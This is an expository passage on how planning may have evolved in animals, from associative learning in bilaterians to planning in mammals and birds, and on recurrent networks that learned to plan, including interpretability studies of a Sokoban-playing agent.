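Associative learning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, is probably the oldest ability that planning draws on. Bennett dates it to the first *bilaterians*, animals with a left and a right side whose descendants include worms, insects and vertebrates. Flatworms, honeybees and rats all show *blocking*, meaning that once they have learned that a light predicts food, they learn little about a tone that comes on with the light. The update rule for stored values explains this, because if the light already predicts food worth 4 and food worth 4 arrives, r − Q is 0, leaving nothing to learn about the tone. Vertebrates and invertebrates also use similar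 chemistry for learning, including NMDA receptors and dopamine.

Jellyfish and sea anemones belong to a branch that split off before the first bilaterians. In 2021 Bennett knew of only one report of associative learning in this branch, and later researchers had failed to replicate it. But in 2023 one research group reported associative learning in a box jellyfish and another reported it in a sea anemone. If these reports are right, the ability is either older than Bennett proposed or evolved more than once. Any date that relies on the out-group condition can change like this, because the evidence for the condition is that nobody has yet found the ability in the out-group.

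A simple way of valuing things by need is also very old. The nematode worm *C. elegans* approaches food smells when it is hungry and often ignores them when it is well fed. Carbon dioxide, which can come from food or from a predator, attracts hungry worms and repels well-fed ones. So a rat can lose interest in food it smells without planning, but it needs to plan to lose interest in food at the far end of a maze arm, because it has to apply its present needs to an outcome it has only predicted.

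Bennett proposes that early vertebrates improved on this older system by learning from events that failed to happen. A rat that finds the left arm of the maze empty should lower the arm's stored value, but it must first notice that food is missing, which requires some idea of when the food should have appeared. In one kind of test, animals learn that a light predicts a shock and can then prevent the shock, although the light stays on. Fish, mice and dogs learn to do this, but crabs, ants and honeybees have failed. Honeybees have also failed to distinguish between intervals of 15, 30, 60 and 120 seconds. These animals are a tiny fraction of living invertebrates, so a single success could again change the estimated date for this ability.

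### The basal ganglia of lampreys

Lampreys are eel-shaped, jawless fish. *The Dopaminergic Control of Movement* describes their behaviour as mostly limited to swimming, steering, foraging and controlling the position of the body, yet their basal ganglia and dopamine system are well developed. The output neurons of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the brain's movement centres. When the striatum inhibits some of these neurons, it allows a particular movement. Wullimann (2011), in *Basal Ganglia*, explains that researchers associated this arrangement with four-limbed vertebrates until the lamprey findings made it look far more ancient.

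An animal needs to select actions and evaluate their results. Stephenson-Jones, Kardamakis and colleagues (2013) found in *Independent circuits in the basal ganglia* that lampreys have a separate circuit for evaluation. It regulates signals to the *habenula*, a small structure that controls the dopamine system in every vertebrate examined, from lampreys to primates. An animal with both circuits has much of what it needs to learn stored values and act on them. This is the best evidence that one part of planning is very old.

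Sten Grillner led the lamprey research with Marcus Stephenson-Jones and others. He and his colleagues argue that evolution kept this core circuit and co-opted it for cognitive and emotional functions. They describe the basal ganglia as many modules of similar design, each controlling one kind of behaviour, such as locomotion or eye movements. They propose that vertebrates acquired new modules as they acquired new behaviours, a process they call exaptation. But the assembly claim is that two existing circuits became connected. Copying a circuit could explain how a planner got a valuation circuit, but not how that circuit came to receive predictions from a map.

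The wiring of the basal ganglia has also changed. *Circuits regulating pleasure and happiness* notes that in lampreys, the basal ganglia send their output mainly to the brainstem. In mammals, they send it mainly through the thalamus to the cortex, as part of a loop between the cortex and the basal ganglia. We would expect this combination of old parts and newer connections if the assembly claim is right, although these connections are with the cortex in general, not with the hippocampus.

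Circuits for selecting actions may be older than vertebrates. *Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms for the selection and maintenance of behavioural activity* (Fiore, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) compares the basal ganglia with the central complex, a structure in the insect brain, and describes similarities in how the two develop and work. If insects and vertebrates inherited this kind of circuit from a common ancestor, it is nearly as old as associative learning. Bennett considers the evidence for a shared origin unclear.

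### Maps in fish

In bony fish such as goldfish, the homologue of the hippocampus is the *dorsolateral telencephalon*, in the upper outer part of the forebrain. The two develop from similar embryonic tissue and have similar circuitry and genetic markers. Goldfish with damage to this region cannot learn where a place is relative to its surroundings, but they can still learn to approach a cue. Bennett reports the same pattern in turtles, along with recordings of place cells in fish. Allen and Fortin (2013) also conclude in *The evolution of episodic memory* that fish, reptiles, birds and mammals inherited the hippocampus from a common ancestor.

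Fish can use their knowledge of a place flexibly. They can reach a familiar goal from many different starting points, including by routes they haven't used before. In one experiment, fish explored a maze without reward and later took the correct path as soon as they had seen a goal, much as Tolman's rats did.

Insects often fail comparable tests. A bee can learn to push aside a cap in the middle of a plate to get food. If an experimenter then moves this cap to the edge and hides food under a different cap in the middle, the bee goes to the old cap. An ant can learn one path from its nest to food and another path back. If an experimenter moves a homebound ant onto the outward path, the ant gets lost, although it only has to turn round. Bennett therefore dates map-based navigation to early vertebrates, though some researchers think a few insects do have maps.

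Latent learning in fish may be evidence against the idea that maps evolved long before planning. A fish that learns from unrewarded trips must be using some kind of world model. If it also compares routes before setting off, planning could be as old as the map. But a fish with a good sense of distances in the maze could choose each turn without comparing imagined routes, and so could the mice in the maze of towers.

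A devaluation test would be more informative. An experimenter could train fish in a maze with a different food in each arm, let them eat one of the foods until they lost interest in it, and then watch which way they turned before they could see or smell either food. A fish that turned away from the devalued food might be using a successor representation instead of planning. But if a fish knew the maze and refused the devalued food when it was in front of it, yet still swam to the arm where that food used to be, it would have a map and a sense of present value without being able to combine them. The assembly claim suggests that some early vertebrates had this same limitation.

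### Added systems or divided loops

In *The Evolution of Memory Systems* (2017), Elisabeth Murray, Steven Wise and Kim Graham propose that new memory systems arose in particular ancestors to deal with the problems those ancestors faced, and that older systems kept working alongside the new ones. In their account, a system for learning from reinforcement came first. Early vertebrates added one for navigation, based on the homologue of the hippocampus, and the ancestors of monkeys and apes later added one for goals, based on the prefrontal cortex.

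In *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates*, Cisek (2022) starts from whole behaviours instead of separate systems. A hungry animal eats when food is present, which reduces both its hunger and the food. If the food runs out while the animal is still hungry, it searches elsewhere until it finds more. Both behaviours are feedback loops that run through the animal and its surroundings. Cisek uses the term *phylogenetic refinement* for the view that evolution extended early loops like these and divided them into more specialised ones.

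Cisek applies this to the *pallium*, the outer part of the early vertebrate forebrain. He proposes that one set of regions, which later gave rise to the neocortex and several other structures, helped the animal exploit nearby food. These regions learned which action suited which situation from bursts of dopamine. The region that became the hippocampus helped the animal search further away by learning gradients, such as a plume of odour, that led to a richer place.

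On this account, the hippocampus began as part of a loop that took hungry animals to food, not as a neutral map that was later connected to value. Prediction and valuation would have shared circuits from the beginning and become more separate as evolution continued. This could explain why researchers find signs of reward in the hippocampal activity of rats and mice.

If evolution joined separate circuits, some living species from early-branching lineages may have good place memory and good reward learning but only weak signals between the two circuits. If evolution divided a shared loop, activity in the hippocampal homologue of these species should depend strongly on hunger, and the same cells should often respond to both places and rewards. Researchers could test these predictions by recording from hungry and well-fed fish or lampreys. Cisek presents his sequence as hypothetical, and a series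 of additions would fit many of the same facts.

### Early mammals at a choice point

Bennett proposes that vicarious trial and error (VTE) emerged in early mammals. Rodents, monkeys and humans all show it, mainly when a decision is hard. Bennett links it to the hippocampus, the ventral striatum and the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of tissue that only mammals have. Early mammals were probably small, nocturnal insect-eaters that lived in trees and hid from much larger reptiles. Leaping to the wrong branch could have been an irreversible mistake, so looking before choosing would have been useful.

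The out-group condition is the weak point. Bennett calls the hypothesis tentative because he knew of no published study that had looked for VTE outside mammals. He also argues that non-mammalian vertebrates other than birds lack sharp-wave ripples, which he takes to be the events in which a mammal simulates its options. But Buzsáki and Tingley point to ripples in the hippocampal counterparts of lizards and fish, and the sweeps that researchers have linked to choice points appear to be theta sequences, not ripples. So a lack of ripples in reptiles would not show that reptiles can't deliberate.

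Looking for VTE in reptiles would be fairly easy, but it might not reveal much about planning. A turtle might look both ways at a fork just to see what is there, or it might plan without moving its head.

The prefrontal cortex may particularly help with difficult planning. Bennett cites work in which rodents with prefrontal damage could still learn to find a hidden platform in a pool, but did worse when they had to start from completely new places. This is compatible with the idea that planning began in a simpler form before the prefrontal cortex expanded. It could also mean the animals had trouble working out where they were.

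Primates may have added the ability to plan for needs they don't yet have. In one experiment, squirrel monkeys that weren't thirsty considered their future thirst when choosing, while rats did not. Bennett connects this ability to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe that appeared in early primates. In the two-arm maze, a rat that has just eaten values food at 1 and water at 3, so it goes right, to the water. If it could carry the food away and keep it until it was hungry again, the food would be worth 4, and left would be the better choice. To see this, the rat would have to predict its own hunger as well as what the arm contains. The comparison between monkeys and rats comes from a single study, so it is weak evidence for when the ability evolved.

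### When planning pays

Planning takes time, and animals in water often have little of it. MacIver and Finlay, in *The neuroecology of the water-to-land transition*, estimate how far away an animal could see a black disk 30 cm across in bright daylight:

| Eye diameter | Coastal water | Very clear water | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 7.2 m | 49.0 m | 480 m |
| 20 mm | 7.5 m | 52.4 m | 801 m |
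| 30 mm | 7.7 m | 54.6 m | 1,076 m |

If a predator approaches at 10 metres per second, an animal with 30 mm eyes has less than a second to react in coastal water and about 108 seconds on land. MacIver and Finlay describe the increase in visual range from water to land as hundredfold. That is about right for a move from coastal water, but from very clear water the increase is only 10 to 20 times.

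Fossils help date this change. Eye sockets roughly tripled in size as vertebrates moved from water to land, between about 385 and 348 million years ago. Larger eyes make little difference to how far an animal can see under water but more than double the distance in air, so these animals were probably already looking out over the water's surface. The fossils don't show what the animals did with the extra time that seeing farther gave them.

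*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) used simulations to find out when planning would help prey survive. The prey had to cross a grid of 15 by 15 cells to reach safety, which took at least 14 moves. The predator moved 1.5 times as fast as the prey on average. It moved towards the prey 75% of the time and at random otherwise.

Some prey planned by simulating up to 5,000 future states before each move, enough to look about six moves ahead. Other prey acted from habit. They chose a route that had previously led a planner to safety, favouring the most successful routes, and followed it to the end whatever the predator did.

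Mugan and MacIver simulated open water as an empty grid in which prey could see between one and five cells ahead. Prey that could see further survived more often and gained more from simulating additional states. But longer sight alone didn't make planning worthwhile, because habit did about as well at every visual range. Successful planners nearly always went round the edge of the grid, and prey could copy this route without planning.

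They then added obstacles that blocked both movement and sight, and let the prey see as far as the obstacles allowed. They measured clutter by its *entropy*, which is 0 for an empty grid and rises to 1 when half the cells are blocked:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of blocked cells. With 25 of the 225 cells blocked, p is 0.11 and the entropy is about 0.5. The same formula gives the approximate numbers of blocked cells below.

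| Entropy | Blocked cells | Survival with planning and habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.3 | 0 to 12 | No significant difference |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 18 to 33 | Higher with planning |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 43 to 71 | No significant difference |

These results come from 20 random layouts at each of ten levels of clutter. The prey could again follow the edge when there were few obstacles, and it had few routes to choose from when there were many. At the middle levels, it could hide behind obstacles or lure the predator to one side, but the best move depended on what the predator had just done. The advantage of planning disappeared when Mugan and MacIver limited the prey's sight to one, three or five cells. In these simulations, planning helped only prey that could see far and had a moderate amount of cover.

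Mugan and MacIver compared the gaps in their grids with those in natural habitats. The layouts that favoured planning resembled savanna, with patches of cover between open areas. Open water and coral reefs resembled layouts where habit worked as well as planning.

Mugan and MacIver also simulated prey that acted from habit in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected parts. These prey survived about as often as those that always planned. This supports the idea that an animal could benefit from planning while leaving most of its behaviour to habit, although the researchers chose the rule for switching and didn't simulate how it might evolve.

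The simulations probably exaggerate the advantage of planning. The prey had a perfect map and knew exactly how the predator chose its moves. Habit was also more rigid than ordinary model-free control, because prey acting from habit couldn't change course when the predator moved. An animal could instead react to the predator without predicting anything, by storing a value for each move at each combination of its own position and the predator's. On an empty grid, that makes 225 × 224 = 50,400 combinations and, with four possible moves, about 200,000 values. Learning so many values would take enormous experience, and the animal would not survive many encounters with a predator. MacIver and Finlay similarly describe planning as learning from hypothetical experience, which is most useful when a real mistake would be fatal.

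The timing is a bigger problem for the story. Vertebrates began to move onto land about 380 million years ago, and mammals appeared more than 100 million years later. Many reptiles have long lived on land with good eyesight, but researchers have found little evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning also requires a large, fast brain, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps considered. Warm-blooded animals may have an advantage because their neurons work faster.

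Mugan and MacIver also think planning probably began in calmer situations than a chase. An early mammal in a new territory might have worked out a route past a predator's den or to an insect nest, partly by smell, and then followed it from habit. This scenario fits what researchers believe about small nocturnal mammals better than a chase across a savanna does. But it means the simulations may explain how planning became more powerful rather than why it first appeared.

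MacIver and Finlay propose that the basal ganglia and frontal cortex learned to attach values to remembered scenes, and that planning arose when the brain combined these values with the maps of the hippocampus. This is close to the claim that brains assembled planning from older circuits. However, the advantage of planning in patchy habitats doesn't favour that claim over the rival view that the map, the values and the link between them evolved together, since planning would have helped either way.

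### Planning with a bird's brain

Birds are a second case in which evolution may have produced planning. Allen and Fortin describe an experiment by Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson in which scrub jays stored worms and peanuts. The jays later remembered what they had stored, where it was, and whether they had stored it 4 or 124 hours earlier. Jays prefer worms, but worms rot, so it makes sense to look for worms after 4 hours and peanuts after 124. A jay that does this might be predicting what it will find in each place and comparing the values, or it might be applying a learned rule to avoid old worms. Bennett cites other evidence that some birds plan their foraging routes and prepare for future needs.

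A bird's forebrain looks very different from a mammal's. Much of the bird tissue that functions like the neocortex is arranged in clusters of neurons instead of six layers. Turtles have a three-layered cortex, more like that of other vertebrates, so Bennett argues that bird and mammal brains both changed a great deal after their last common ancestor. He therefore considers birds a poor guide to what that ancestor could do.

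Birds have a hippocampus homologous to that of mammals. Li, Shang and colleagues (2020) report in *The Role of Hp-NCL Network in Goal-Directed Routing Information Encoding of Bird* that some of its cells respond to places, although a pigeon's are less precise than a rat's and often respond to several places each. The *nidopallium caudolaterale* (NCL), another region of the bird brain, serves many of the same functions as the prefrontal cortex. Pigeons with NCL damage struggle when an experimenter reverses which choice is rewarded, and NCL activity depends on how large a reward will be and how long it will take to arrive. Li and colleagues attribute the NCL's resemblance to the prefrontal cortex to parallel evolution, not shared descent.

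If birds plan, evolution may have combined an old hippocampal map with newer forebrain regions twice. This would support the assembly claim by suggesting that the map is easy to put to new uses. But Li and colleagues report few direct connections between the hippocampus and the NCL, and no solid evidence that information passes from one to the other. Predictions about places would have to reach the circuits that value them by some other route. Researchers could find that route and cut it in a bird that had passed a devaluation test, to see whether planning depends on the same kind of link in birds as it may in mammals.

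Mammals and birds might instead have inherited some of this ability. Allen and Fortin argue that memory for particular events in both groups depends mainly on a circuit they inherited from a common ancestor. Their argument is about memory, but the same could be true of planning.

Whether planning appears to have evolved once or separately in mammals and birds depends on which other reptiles can plan. Suppose that mammals and birds plan but lizards, turtles and crocodiles don't. Separate origins would require two gains. A single origin in the common ancestor of mammals and birds would require one gain and three losses, in lizards, turtles and crocodiles. Separate origins look more likely because they require fewer changes. But if researchers found that turtles and crocodiles can plan, a single origin would require only one gain and one loss, so both histories would require two changes.

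This count treats gains and losses as equally likely, although a complex ability is probably easier to lose than to evolve. If one gain counts as much as three losses, the two histories are equally simple even when only mammals and birds plan. If a gain counts for more, a single origin is simpler.

### Old circuits and unknown abilities

If planning was assembled from older circuits, each part of the planning system should still do other work. A circuit's current uses in rats can't show which use came first. But lampreys also use their basal ganglia to control movement, and goldfish use their hippocampal homologue to learn places, so these uses probably go back to early vertebrates.

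The claim that brains assembled planning from older parts also requires those parts to have existed before planning did. Evidence from lampreys and fish gives good reason to think that the valuation circuit and the map are older than mammals and birds. But these parts are older than planning only if early vertebrates couldn't plan, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

An animal that can plan may still fail a planning test because it is frightened, isn't hungry or doesn't understand the apparatus. Suppose a test reveals planning only 30% of the time in species that can plan and never in species that can't. A biologist who thinks there is a 50% chance that lizards can plan, and then sees them fail three independent tests, should still think the chance is about 26%. If nobody has tested them, the biologist has no reason to change the estimate.

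Fossils are unlikely to settle the question. A skull can preserve the size of the eyes and the rough shape of the brain, but not the connections between neurons or the choices the animal made. Even if living lampreys can't plan, early vertebrates might have been able to, because lampreys have been evolving for as long as mammals since their lines split and could have lost the ability.

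## Artificial networks that came to plan through gradient training

Researchers can save copies of an artificial network throughout its training and change any connection to see what happens, whereas biologists can't watch planning evolve. Some researchers have trained networks to use a built-in simulator of their actions, while others have trained networks without a simulator and later found plans inside them. The networks without simulators suggest that gradient training can produce planning without ready-made parts, though their designers built in other kinds of help.

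### A network with a built-in simulator

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Kristopher Jensen, Guillaume Hennequin and Marcelo Mattar trained a *recurrent network*, in which activity at one step feeds into the next, to find its way around small mazes. Each maze was a 4 by 4 grid, and an agent that left on one side reappeared on the opposite side. In each 20-second episode, the network first had to find a hidden goal. Every time it reached the goal, it restarted from a random square and had to find its way back. The walls and the goal changed between episodes. The weights stayed fixed after training, so the network had to keep track of each new goal through the activity of its 100 units.

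At each step, the network could either move in one of four directions or run a *rollout*, a simulated sequence of actions and predicted states. A rollout works like this:

1. The world model predicts which square is most likely to hold the goal.
2. The network picks a simulated move, using the same probabilities it would use for a real one.
3. The world model predicts which square the move leads to.
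4. The network receives this square as input, as if it had really moved there, and picks another simulated move.
5. The rollout stops when the simulated path reaches the predicted goal, or after eight moves.
6. The network goes back to its state before the rollout, with an extra input that lists the simulated moves and indicates whether they reached the goal.

A rollout took 120 milliseconds of the episode and a real move took 400, so a rollout was worth running if it saved more than 0.3 of a move on average. A 10% chance of avoiding a four-move detour would be enough, since that saves an average of 0.4 of a move.

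The trained networks ran rollouts on about 30% of steps. Over 20 seconds, that comes to about 19 rollouts and 44 moves, compared with 50 moves without rollouts. When the researchers prevented rollouts, the networks collected less reward. They also collected less when they ran the same number of rollouts at random times, so they had learned when rollouts were useful.

The researchers also forced the networks to run rollouts just after first finding the goal. The more rollouts the networks ran, up to at least 15, the fewer moves they needed to get back to it. This effect was much weaker when the researchers withheld the rollouts' results, so the benefit came mainly from those results rather than from extra time to compute. A network became more likely to make the first simulated move if the rollout reached the goal, and less likely to make it if the rollout failed. A single rollout tests only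 one path, but a failure makes the other moves more likely, so several rollouts in a row can work through the options.

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar gave the network the option to simulate and specified the form in which it received the results. They also gave the world model its own training signal, which rewarded correct predictions of the next square and the goal. The network learned through training when to simulate and how to use the results. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can learn to use a simulator, but not how one could arise.

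This case resembles the assembly claim in one respect. The researchers did not let the gradient pass through the rollouts, so training never adjusted the simulated moves to make them more informative. Rollouts were useful because they reused move probabilities that the network had learned for acting. But the network could run rollouts from the start of its 8 million training episodes, so its planning did not build on older parts that had already worked for a long time.

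Rollouts were more common early in training and in smaller networks. This suggests that simulation can make up for a lack of experience or computing capacity. The networks did not arbitrate between two controllers, because practice and simulation both changed the same move probabilities.

### Thinking times and rat replay

The researchers gave the maze task to 94 people online. They estimated how long people thought before each move by allowing for the time needed to see the maze and press a key, which they measured in episodes that showed the best path. People thought longer when they were far from the goal and before the first move of a trip, and the networks ran more rollouts in the same situations.

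People's thinking times correlated fairly weakly with the network's probability of running a rollout. The average correlation was 0.186, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. Distance to the goal alone gave a higher correlation, 0.272. When the researchers controlled for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.070, or about 0.5% of the variation. That is above chance, but it is weak evidence that people were running anything like a rollout. People also did well in the maze straight after reading the instructions, whereas the networks needed millions of episodes.

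For the comparison with rats, the researchers reanalysed Widloski and Foster's recordings from an arena with movable walls. The first step of a replay matched the rat's next move more often when the replay reached the home well without crossing a wall. A rat that had already decided on the right way home could produce the same result, so the researchers looked at pauses with at least three replays and found that successive replays became more likely to reach home. The third replay did so clearly more often than the first, but the evidence that the second did was weaker (p = 0.068). The trend was absent when the rat did not know where the next reward would be.

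This is what we would expect if each replay improved the rat's plan and the improved plan shaped the next replay. But we would also expect it if rats tend to stop replaying once a replay reaches home, because the earlier replays in a series would then mostly be failures. This second explanation is less likely because the rats had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway. As in the open arena, replay may also just have reflected a route that another part of the brain was working out.

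### Adding a planner to an existing map

A closer artificial parallel to the assembly claim would start with a network that already did something else. *REMI* (2025) describes a planning network connected to a model of grid cells that had already learned path integration. The planner received the grid-cell patterns for the current position and the target, and produced a series of speeds and directions. Training adjusted the planner to bring the current pattern closer to the target pattern at each step. It learned to plan paths from only 128 pairs of start and end points.

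So a network that tracks position can also help find routes. But the researchers supplied the target and decided which networks to connect, and the planner never had to choose between targets of different value. The most useful test of the assembly claim would be to compare this planner with one connected to an untrained grid-cell network. If the second planner needed much more training to plan equally well, the difference would show how much the older network contributed.

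*Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) reports that a network can use random exploration to learn representations that support goal-directed behaviour, without any training to improve its choices. Tolman's rats similarly learned a maze without reward. However, the researchers designed the planning rules by hand and acknowledge that their framework doesn't explain how animals acquire such rules. In both projects, the world model had a use before planning, but people connected it to planning, a step that the assembly claim attributes to evolution.

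### Learning Sokoban without a simulator

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level impossible to finish. The levels researchers usually use for training have four boxes and four targets on an 8 by 8 board.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and his colleagues introduced a recurrent network for this kind of task, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, with no separate world model and no search routine. It solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which they took as a sign of planning. But the network could have used the extra time in other ways, and they didn't look inside it for plans.

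The most studied version of the DRC has three layers, each of which runs three times before every move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates each square mainly from that square and its neighbours. This design gives the network a layout that matches the board and lets information spread across it step by step, both of which help it find routes. The network was also trained to predict future reward. It therefore did not have to develop everything from scratch, although it was not trained to predict the next state of the board.

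In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a DRC and looked for plans in it using *probes*, which are simple programs trained to read particular information from a network's activity. One probe predicted which way a box would next move from each square. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

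A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the network's activity to make the probe indicate a different direction. The network then made the corresponding move 49% of the time. It often avoided pushes that would trap a box, but in 82.5% of cases the researchers could produce at least one of the three alternative moves without trapping the box. With a similar probe for the agent's own movements, the figures were only 7% and 21%.

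### Steering the network onto a longer route

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) defined planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting under their influence. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given only the board. The activity therefore contained information about the agent's future moves that a simple probe couldn't get from the board alone.

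To test whether this information affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. The researchers changed its activity to represent "never" on squares along the short route, and to represent the first step of the long route. They tried this in 200 levels where the routes were for the agent and 200 where they were for a box. As a control, they made random changes of about the same size. The table gives the percentage of levels that the network solved by the long route.

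| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random change | Box's route | Box's route, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes also sent the agent along the long route in about 30% of levels, so some of the effect may come from disrupting the network. The result is clearest for the box's route in layer 3, which random changes rarely altered. The plans that the probes found also changed to follow the new route, which would be hard to explain if the network were only reacting to the boxes' current positions.

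In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether AI research agents could make the same discoveries. They gave the agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it planned, without giving them internet access or the original results. Du and Chung had divided the original paper into 11 findings, and the agents' reports included 8.33 of them on average. The agents were better at finding plans with probes than at explaining the plans or using them to change behaviour. The agents' findings give some support to the probe results, but they aren't fully independent, because Stephen Chung worked on both papers. The language models behind the agents may also have been trained on the original paper.

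### Building and revising a route

Bush and colleagues watched plans develop by applying their probes after each round of internal computation. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often in several places at once. In some levels, the agent first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box would go to which target. When they made the agent wait for five steps, its plans became more accurate over the 15 additional rounds of computation.

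They interpreted this as a search from both ends that evaluates routes as it goes. The 2024 study was more cautious. It defined search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value. Its researchers could not find a representation of each plan's value, and concluded with low confidence that the network did not search in this sense. The examples from Bush and colleagues show revision, but a network could revise a blocked route without giving each alternative a value.

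Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, helped to resolve this by examining the connections themselves. Each of the three layers has 32 *channels*, one for each number it stores per square, for a total of 96. They identified 59 that represented future paths. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Part of this difference arose because there were more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%.

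The network builds a route by spreading activity between squares. If a box can move right, the connections pass activity to the square on its right, and similar connections pass it backwards from the target. These connections represent where a move leads, so they form part of a world model. Walls produce negative activity, which can spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes remain, the channels for different directions inhibit each other until only the strongest is active. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two equally good routes both stayed active.

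The network tends to choose shorter routes without measuring their length. Suppose a route grows by one square from each end in every round. A gap of 6 squares then closes after 3 rounds and a gap of 10 after 5, so the shorter route usually becomes active at the box first and suppresses the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this explanation to make the network take the longer of two routes. They found similar connections in four other networks, so the method was not unique to one training run.

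The path activity seems to serve as a value, since it favours moves towards targets, suppresses blocked moves and determines which route the network selects. That may be why the earlier search for a separate value failed. Under this report's definition, the network plans, but its comparison of values is crude. Every target in Sokoban is worth the same and never becomes less attractive, so the network doesn't have to weigh food worth 1 against water worth 3, as the well-fed rat does. Sokoban therefore tests predicting and selecting routes much more than valuing different outcomes.

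Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained network that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. They note that training penalised every step, whereas the strength of the path activity doesn't reflect a route's length. The network's internal values therefore differ from the training reward, but this has little effect on behaviour because shorter routes still tend to win.

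The Sokoban results count against the idea that planning always requires parts that were useful separately. Nobody first trained this network to predict moves or to navigate without boxes. In the trained network, the same connections extend routes and spread something like value, so there is no obvious link between a map and a valuation circuit that an experimenter could cut. This is closer to the main rival of the assembly claim, which holds that the parts developed together for planning. But the results show only that gradient training can produce planning this way when the architecture suits the task.

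### Moving in circles to gain time

The Sokoban network had no built-in option to stop and think, but it used extra moves as a substitute. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes left a square and returned to it without touching a box, usually within the first five steps of a level. Each step lost 0.1 points and finishing a level earned 10, so a four-step circle would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points.

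Plans at the start of these circles were worse than at comparable moments elsewhere, and they improved about 60% faster per step. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced individual circles with waits of the same length, the agent followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

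In a further experiment, the researchers trained networks that could also wait in place, with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving. These networks waited more as the penalty for waiting shrank, but the total number of steps they spent waiting or going in circles stayed roughly constant. Together, these tests make it likely that most of the circles gave the network time to compute, although some were probably accidents.

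Extra time helped mainly by preventing early mistakes. In levels that the network solved only when given six steps of waiting, without the wait it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too soon, which could block the way for the others. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar's networks had an explicit option to take more time for a better decision, but the Sokoban network learned to do something similar with ordinary moves. A network therefore doesn't need a separate action for thinking, as long as it can keep computing while the agent moves.

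### A world model in the connections

A different kind of recurrent network can also learn to store a world model in the connections that produce its plans. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) first describes a hand-designed network in which each unit represents being in one place at one future time. Two units excite each other if an agent could travel between their places in the time that separates them. Units that represent different places at the same time inhibit each other.

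Suppose water is two moves away, to the right of a fork. Reward input activates the unit for "right arm in two moves", which excites the unit for "fork in one move". The agent's current position also excites the fork unit, because the fork is next to the agent. Activity settles into a connected path from the agent to the water. The whole path is active at once, whereas a rollout simulates one step after another.

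The researchers then trained ordinary recurrent networks by gradient descent on tasks in which rewards could change from moment to moment. They report that these networks developed the same kind of representations, dynamics and connections as the hand-designed network. The trained networks received the true rewards as input, so they had to learn to find good paths but not to work out the reward at each place.

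One reviewer of an earlier version of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* objected that these inputs might already contain most of the plan. The objection seems too strong for the task in which every square had a different reward at every moment. A large reward four moves away is no use if it disappears after two, and the network still had to find a connected path that collected as much reward as possible. But the reviewer is right that a brain would have to produce these inputs somehow, and doing so could require planning.

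Another reviewer pointed out that the tasks covered only short periods and had few branches. Networks trained on tasks of fixed length may also develop activity related to time whether or not they plan in this way. If the researchers' interpretation is right, training can build a world model together with a way to choose paths. But the experiment leaves valuation outside the network, so it doesn't test how either could become connected to a circuit that computes value.

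### When planning appears during training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their Sokoban network after every million moves for the first 50 million. They measured how well probes could read its plans and how many more levels it solved if it waited five steps before acting. The two measures increased together. This suggests that the network benefits from extra time because of its plans, although many abilities improve during training and could produce a similar correlation.

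Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar timescale. Most of the benefit from waiting appeared within the first 70 million steps, and the benefit grew slightly until about 200 million. After that, it stayed steady on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones. They speculate that the network became better at deciding when to take extra time on medium levels, so forced waiting helped less.

Sokoban's rewards may have made it easier for planning to develop gradually. In an episode of 120 steps, an agent that places no boxes scores −12, and one that places a single box and leaves it there scores −11. An agent that places all four and finishes in 30 steps scores 11, because it loses 3 points for its steps and gains 4 for the boxes and 10 for finishing. A network that can find only short routes therefore has an advantage over one that can find none. This is similar to a partial connection in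 a brain that already benefits an animal, except that people designed Sokoban's rewards to favor partial success.

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical example of how the parts of a search can develop in order. It analyses a simplified *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, as it learns to search a branching tree for a goal. Training begins with shallow trees. The network first learns to go down from the top and to turn back at a dead end, but it still cannot reliably track which branches it has tried, especially after a long search. Turning back helps in a shallow tree before the network can search reliably, but it helps only with searching.

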